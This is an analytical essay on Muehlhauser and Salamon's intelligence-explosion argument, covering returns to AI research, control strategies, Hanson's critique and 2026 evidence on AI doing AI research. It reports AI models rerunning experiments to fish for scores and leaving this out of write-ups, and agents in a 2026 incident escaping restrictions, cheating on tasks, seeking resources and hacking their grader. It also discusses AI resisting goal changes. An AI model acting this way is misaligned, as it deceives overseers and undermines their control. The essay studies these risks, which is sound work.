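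Muehlhauser and Salamon agree with McDermott about P and NP, but not about what an explosion requires. His definition requires the program at each step to be able to solve, in polynomial time, every problem of a given size in one of the hardest classes in NP. They reply that an AI could vastly outperform humans without this ability, which humans also lack. The reply succeeds, but it shows only that this particular mathematical barrier does not prevent superintelligence.

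How quickly research gets harder is a separate question. Muehlhauser and Salamon say that running out of easy discoveries could delay human-level AI, but they never ask whether it would also slow down a self-improving AI. The answer greatly affects how fast such an AI would improve. Suppose AI does all the research, an AI twice as capable does twice as much research per month, and the first doubling of its ability takes 12 months.

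Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take less than four years. If each requires twice as much, every doubling takes 12 months and all ten take a decade. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and all ten take about 113 years. Each improvement speeds up later research in all three cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

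In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what returns an AI would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He pointed to human evolution, in which natural selection kept favoring larger brains for millions of years even though they used more energy. That would be surprising if extra brainpower had quickly stopped being worth the energy. This is some evidence against steeply falling returns, but the benefit of a bigger brain to an early human is very different from the benefit of another year of AI research. Yudkowsky was writing about the general thesis, not defending this chapter, and he wanted others to build formal models of the returns.

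Two 2025 papers from the research group Forethought also analyzed the general thesis. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguished between AI that improves its own software, AI that designs better chips and AI that produces more chips. The first could be fastest because it would not require building factories. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson asked how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research on it doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress can accelerate. Based on past progress, they thought it might well do so, although the data left much room for doubt, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold AI researchers back.

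The philosopher David Thorstad is much more skeptical in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His main targets are Good, Chalmers and Bostrom, but his objections apply to Muehlhauser and Salamon too. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth, and that an extraordinary claim needs stronger evidence than its defenders have given. One of his examples is the computer chip, where economists estimated that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

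That is less of a problem for an intelligence explosion than it sounds. Chips went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so the research needed for each doubling grew by only about 15 percent, far less than the 100 percent at which progress would stop accelerating in the example above. Thorstad's better point is that doubling the hardware need not double the intelligence. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as with chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. Whether returns look steep or flat therefore depends partly on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

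Thorstad is right that the defenders have to show that returns are high enough, and Muehlhauser and Salamon do not try. They mention the debate about how fast and how local the "takeoff" would be, and whether it would end with one superintelligence in charge or several in balance, but decline to discuss it. They need to address speed, though, because they define an intelligence explosion as fairly rapid. Their premises make it likely that AI would pass human level and keep improving, but don't establish how fast.

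### AI doing AI research in 2026

AI companies have begun to measure parts of this loop. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a study of how its own researchers use AI agents. OpenAI estimated how often agents finished delegated research tasks without human intervention. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

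The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*) but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Uneven abilities like these create bottlenecks. But it would be wrong to put 46 percent into the formula as the share of research that AI can do, because the figure covers only tasks of a certain length that someone thought worth handing over, and people still had to set the goals and check the results.

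Copying is already useful. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times the earlier figure. For more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Running time doesn't measure useful work, however, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

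*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could do a whole research project alone. Epoch gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and no internet access. Each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen this method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after Epoch allowed for how much Sol's method slowed down training. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

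Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Someone therefore had to check everything the models reported, and slow human tasks like this limit the speed-up. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not match it, so having the idea was not the only difficulty. The experiment is good evidence that the loop could not yet run unaided. Because it covered a single research problem and made the AI work without human colleagues, it reveals little about how much AI speeds up a human team.

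METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed that second question. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The assessment included no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

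This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it is weaker evidence on whether the process will run away. In the example above, handing half of the research to AI would roughly double the pace at first, whether each new doubling of ability needed 1.5 times or three times as much research as the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and he infers that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. The absence of strong diminishing returns is evidence for an explosion, but it comes from about a year of faster progress while people were still doing much of the work, when diminishing returns would be hardest to see.

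## Why the outcome was thought to depend on control

The third claim is that the result of an intelligence explosion depends on whether anyone controls it. This claim is about what a superintelligence would do with its abilities. The printed version argues from superintelligence to catastrophe in about a page, so most of the premises are very brief.

### From superior intelligence to harm

Muehlhauser and Salamon think people could no more negotiate with a superintelligence than chimpanzees or dolphins can negotiate with humans. Machines would surpass humans in manufacturing, gathering resources, science, strategy and social skills. They compare humanity to the apes who watched humans invent fire, farming, guns and planes and then take over the planet, except that people might see the whole change within one lifetime. These comparisons are a little unfair to people, who can at least talk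 and make agreements, but agreements are not much use to people who cannot enforce them.

This imbalance matters, in Muehlhauser and Salamon's view, because intelligence would not make an AI benevolent. They follow Bostrom in arguing that intelligence can serve any final goal. A chess program, for example, keeps trying to win as it gets stronger. An AI would also resist changes to its goals and try to acquire resources, since both help with almost any final goal.

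Developers would therefore have to give the AI good goals before it became too powerful to correct. This is hard because human preferences are complex, and a goal that leaves out one important thing can lead to a terrible result. For example, an AI that maximizes how happy people say they are might find it easiest to control what they say. Muehlhauser and Salamon doubt that teaching an AI through reward and punishment would be any easier.

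An AI not designed to preserve what humans value might destroy it as a side effect, just as engineers who dam a valley drown the animals there without wishing them harm. Muehlhauser and Salamon quote Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else."

### "Could" and "by default"

Muehlhauser and Salamon are inconsistent about how likely an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is to be catastrophic. They introduce the third claim by saying that such an explosion could destroy everything of value. When they discuss convergent instrumental goals, they write that these suggest "the default outcome from advanced AI is human extinction". Three pages later, they write that the creation of self-improving AI "may be detrimental by default".

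"Default" might mean what would happen if nobody made a serious effort to prevent it. Extinction could be the default in that sense and still be unlikely, because developers do make an effort. Or "default" might mean what will probably happen. That stronger claim needs the further premise that the AI people actually build will probably have goals that conflict with human survival, and that nothing will stop it from pursuing them. The fact that most possible goals would give an AI a reason to take resources from people does not establish this premise, because developers do not pick goals at random. They try to produce systems that behave as they want, so the danger depends on how often and how badly they fail.

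MIRI has since argued for the missing premise. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) call human extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They argue that superintelligent AI is very likely to be goal-oriented and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Not all experts who take the danger seriously think extinction is the most likely result. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years, but that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 percent.

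Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from building AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, so it is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument is compatible with this view, since they wrote the chapter to influence those choices.

Amodei has also complained that arguments for doom contain a hidden assumption that the AI will be obsessed with a single, coherent, narrow goal. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of his views, one commenter replied that this is a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption. That may be true of the wider literature, but Muehlhauser and Salamon give very little argument for it themselves. In a footnote, they cite Omohundro's view that AIs will converge on a strict division between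 their goals and their cognitive abilities, and concede that early brain emulations may be an exception.

### Four ways to keep control

Muehlhauser and Salamon prefer to solve the problem with Friendly AI, which would have a stable and desirable utility function. Its developers would have to specify the right goals and make sure the AI keeps them while it rewrites itself, including when it changes its basic picture of the world. For example, if an AI's goal is to protect "people" and it adopts a new physics in which nothing corresponds exactly to its old concept of a person, it needs a way to work out what the goal now refers to.

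The reward for success would be very large. Muehlhauser and Salamon write that curing cancer ultimately depends on being smart enough to figure out how, and that a Friendly AI could make such discoveries much sooner than people would.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who thought Friendly AI might be too difficult, proposed a global "Nanny AI" that would hold back the singularity while people decided what kind they wanted. Muehlhauser and Salamon would welcome the extra time, but they suspect that the Nanny is "FAI-complete", or nearly so, meaning that its builders would first have to solve all the problems of Friendly AI. The Nanny would also need precise goals that stayed the same while it improved itself. The objection is plausible, because an AI strong enough to restrain every laboratory would be very dangerous if its goals were slightly wrong. Still, they do not show that a limited, temporary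 goal would be as hard to specify as everything humans value.

Other researchers wanted to constrain the AI from outside by confining it, deterring it, or shutting it down if it behaved dangerously. One reader of the draft suggested arranging the world so that an AI would see that working against people was bad for its own goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon object that all such measures pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and they would not be confident that the humans would win. This is a strong objection to relying on external constraints forever, but a much weaker one to using them on systems near the human level. In a footnote, they allow that people might constrain the first self-improving AIs just long enough to develop a Friendly one.

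The last option is an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. Muehlhauser and Salamon say that it has dangers of its own but leave the details to other authors. One danger is that people would act on its answers, so it could still influence the world. Companies also have a commercial reason to build AI that does more than answer questions, and by 2025 they were selling agents that carry out tasks.

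Even if an Oracle or external constraints worked, Muehlhauser and Salamon argue, they might only delay the risk. Once one team has built a constrained AI, other teams may not be far behind, and some will be less careful. Suppose that ten teams each have a 95 percent chance of keeping their AI under control, independently of one another. The chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

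With twenty teams, the chance that all of them build safe AI falls to 36 percent. Muehlhauser and Salamon answer that a Friendly AI with enough of a head start could permanently prevent anyone from creating unsafe AI. That would remove the risk from the other teams, but it would also give one system, and perhaps its makers, a veto over everyone else.

### Putting safety research first

Muehlhauser and Salamon advised pursuing "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. They adapted the idea from Bostrom, who in 2002 recommended differential technological development, which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought this was too narrow because safe AI also depended on solving problems in decision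 theory and the theory of value. For example, a proof that an agent will keep its goals when it rewrites itself would count as intellectual progress, though it is not a technology. They wanted work on safety to outpace work on capabilities so that the first superhuman AI would be a safe one.

Muehlhauser and Salamon add that humanity "may not get a second chance". The draft applied this warning to the first attempt to implement AI safely, but a reader pointed out that people had already failed at that countless times without disaster. The printed version applies the warning only to superhuman AI.

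Another reader raised a more serious problem. Developers who give up dangerous technologies on their own may lose the lead to others, and with it their influence over the outcome. Restraint would therefore have to be global, but the world might not coordinate until shortly before sophisticated AI arrived. He hoped that market forces would help, since few customers apart from the military would buy unsafe machines. But he also noted that societies accept road deaths in exchange for speed, and might accept a similar trade with AI.

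Muehlhauser and Salamon do not answer this objection in the printed version. The objection applies much more to slowing capabilities than to speeding up safety research, which a developer can fund without falling far behind. But the two kinds of work are not always easy to separate. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control but also more useful, which attracts investment in more powerful models.

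The proposals of 2026 account for the problem of one-sided restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower progress in capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic commits to taking only the first of his three steps on its own, which is to give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access. Limiting the pace of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. But companies have shown some restraint without waiting for an agreement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

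Amodei also disagrees with Muehlhauser and Salamon about timing. They wanted researchers to solve the theoretical problems before anyone built AI. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now that the models can act as agents and deceive people, he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He has an obvious interest in saying that the models had to be built first, but much current safety research does consist of experiments on them.

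### Hanson's objection

In a commentary that Eden and colleagues printed directly after the chapter, Robin Hanson says he thinks Muehlhauser and Salamon have mistaken a very old problem for a new one. He starts from three historical trends. Humanity's total power has consistently grown, which long ago allowed larger populations and more recently also raised individual incomes. This growth has sped up, mostly in big jumps from primates to humans, then to farming, then to industry. Human values have also changed, and they changed faster when power grew faster. These changes came largely through genes at first and now come mostly through culture.

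People live at least as long as they used to, so each person now sees more change in a lifetime. Older people increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. Hanson thinks it matters that these descendants will have more power and different values, but hardly matters whether they are machines or "biological meat", or whether their power comes from intelligence or physical strength.

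To make the point, he quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon with "machines" and "AI" replaced by "descendants", and tells readers about the change. In his quotation, which apparently comes from the earlier draft, humans could not negotiate because the machines could produce anything humans had to offer more effectively themselves. The printed chapter has the comparison with chimpanzees and dolphins instead.

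The draft gave a poor reason. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in the operating room. Likewise, machines that were better than people at everything might gain from trading with people. But trade would protect people only if the machines respected people's property and people could earn enough to live on.

Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Hanson observes that Muehlhauser and Salamon are not satisfied with modest success and are wary even of exact emulations of human brains, because these may have no clear "slot" for desirable goals. He calls their alternative "value totalitarianism", by analogy with political totalitarians, who sacrifice economic growth to keep political control. Value totalitarians would sacrifice growth in power until they could be sure of controlling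 their descendants' values.

Hanson doubts that this is feasible. For it to work, AI with a transparent design would have to be early and efficient, and either every team would have to agree to use good values or the first successful team would have to use them and then stop all the others. He is also wary of the concentration of power that even an attempt would require. He writes that people teach their children values but are often revolted by the idea of brainwashing children until they can no longer question what they have learned. Still, he ends by admitting that value totalitarianism is among the responses worth considering.

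Hanson is right about the power involved, since Muehlhauser and Salamon imagine a Friendly AI that could permanently stop other teams. His label is less fair to differential intellectual progress, which people can pursue partly by doing more safety research.

Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered a similar argument in a footnote. Hanson, in a 2012 response to Chalmers, had argued that conflicts between generations were generic and that Chalmers gave no reason to think the singularity made them interestingly different. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave one reason, taken from Bostrom: this transition could cause the extinction of the whole human species, not just of particular peoples. They also referred readers to Chalmers's reply.

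Extinction does differ from losing an ordinary conflict between generations. When the old lose to the young, their children still share most of their genes, their language and many of their tastes, and later generations can revive what their parents abandoned. Nobody could do that after extinction. But the footnote does not resolve Hanson's doubts about feasibility or concentrated power, because the proposed remedy for an unprecedented danger can still be unworkable or oppressive. It also leaves open how much machines would inherit from people without special effort. Hanson's comparison is a good one if machines would share human values about as much as children do, but it fails if they would share almost none.

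MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) have since taken up the worry about power in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, would not guarantee a good outcome. People who controlled a superintelligence could use it to seize power, and faster science could produce new weapons. They also argue that some safeguards, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. Their argument directly challenges the second half of the third claim, because an explosion could be under someone's control and still go badly for everyone else.

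In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei's plan. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race.

### The premises and today's models

Muehlhauser and Salamon warned that opaque AI designs might have no clear place to specify goals, and the leading models of 2026 do not have one. Developers train a large neural network on text and then reward the behavior they want. Nobody can open the network and edit its utility function, or even confirm that it has one. So companies rely on reward and punishment, the method that Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted would be any easier than specifying values directly. Training also changes a model's abilities and behavior together, so current systems are quite unlike an AI that becomes more intelligent while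 its original goals stay fixed.

Results have been better in one way than the chapter might lead readers to expect, because models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, so nobody has to write those values out in full. It is still difficult to get a model to act on them reliably, especially in situations unlike its training. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would want, but he remains very worried about future systems.

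The events of summer 2026 gave him good reason. OpenAI's agents began to escape their restrictions in May and were attacking other companies' systems by July, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an update to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same name. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. Amodei adds that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the system that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the group.

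This incident is much better evidence for convergent instrumental goals than anything available in 2012, because the agents sought resources while working on ordinary tasks. The self-sacrifice is also consistent with such goals, since an agent has reason to survive only to the extent that survival helps it achieve its goals. However, the incident does not show that the agents had a stable final goal they would have pursued everywhere. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, though Amodei fears a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic.

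An AI might be dangerous even without consistently bad goals. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90 percent confident that current AIs try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he is about 80 percent confident that this is on track to remain true of early superintelligences. He still thinks the remaining inputs could create a more than 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he thought most of the risk came from AIs with consistently bad goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon considered only the risk from such AIs.

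Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It acknowledges that it could be wrong in several ways, for example because its models might recognize tests more often than it believes, or because their capabilities might change suddenly as it makes them larger. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

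METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but not with all the reasons for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk of catastrophe was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. They based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

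Closer access would help, but Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only better at the benchmarks.

Even if the risk is low now, it may not stay low, especially if AI is speeding up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.
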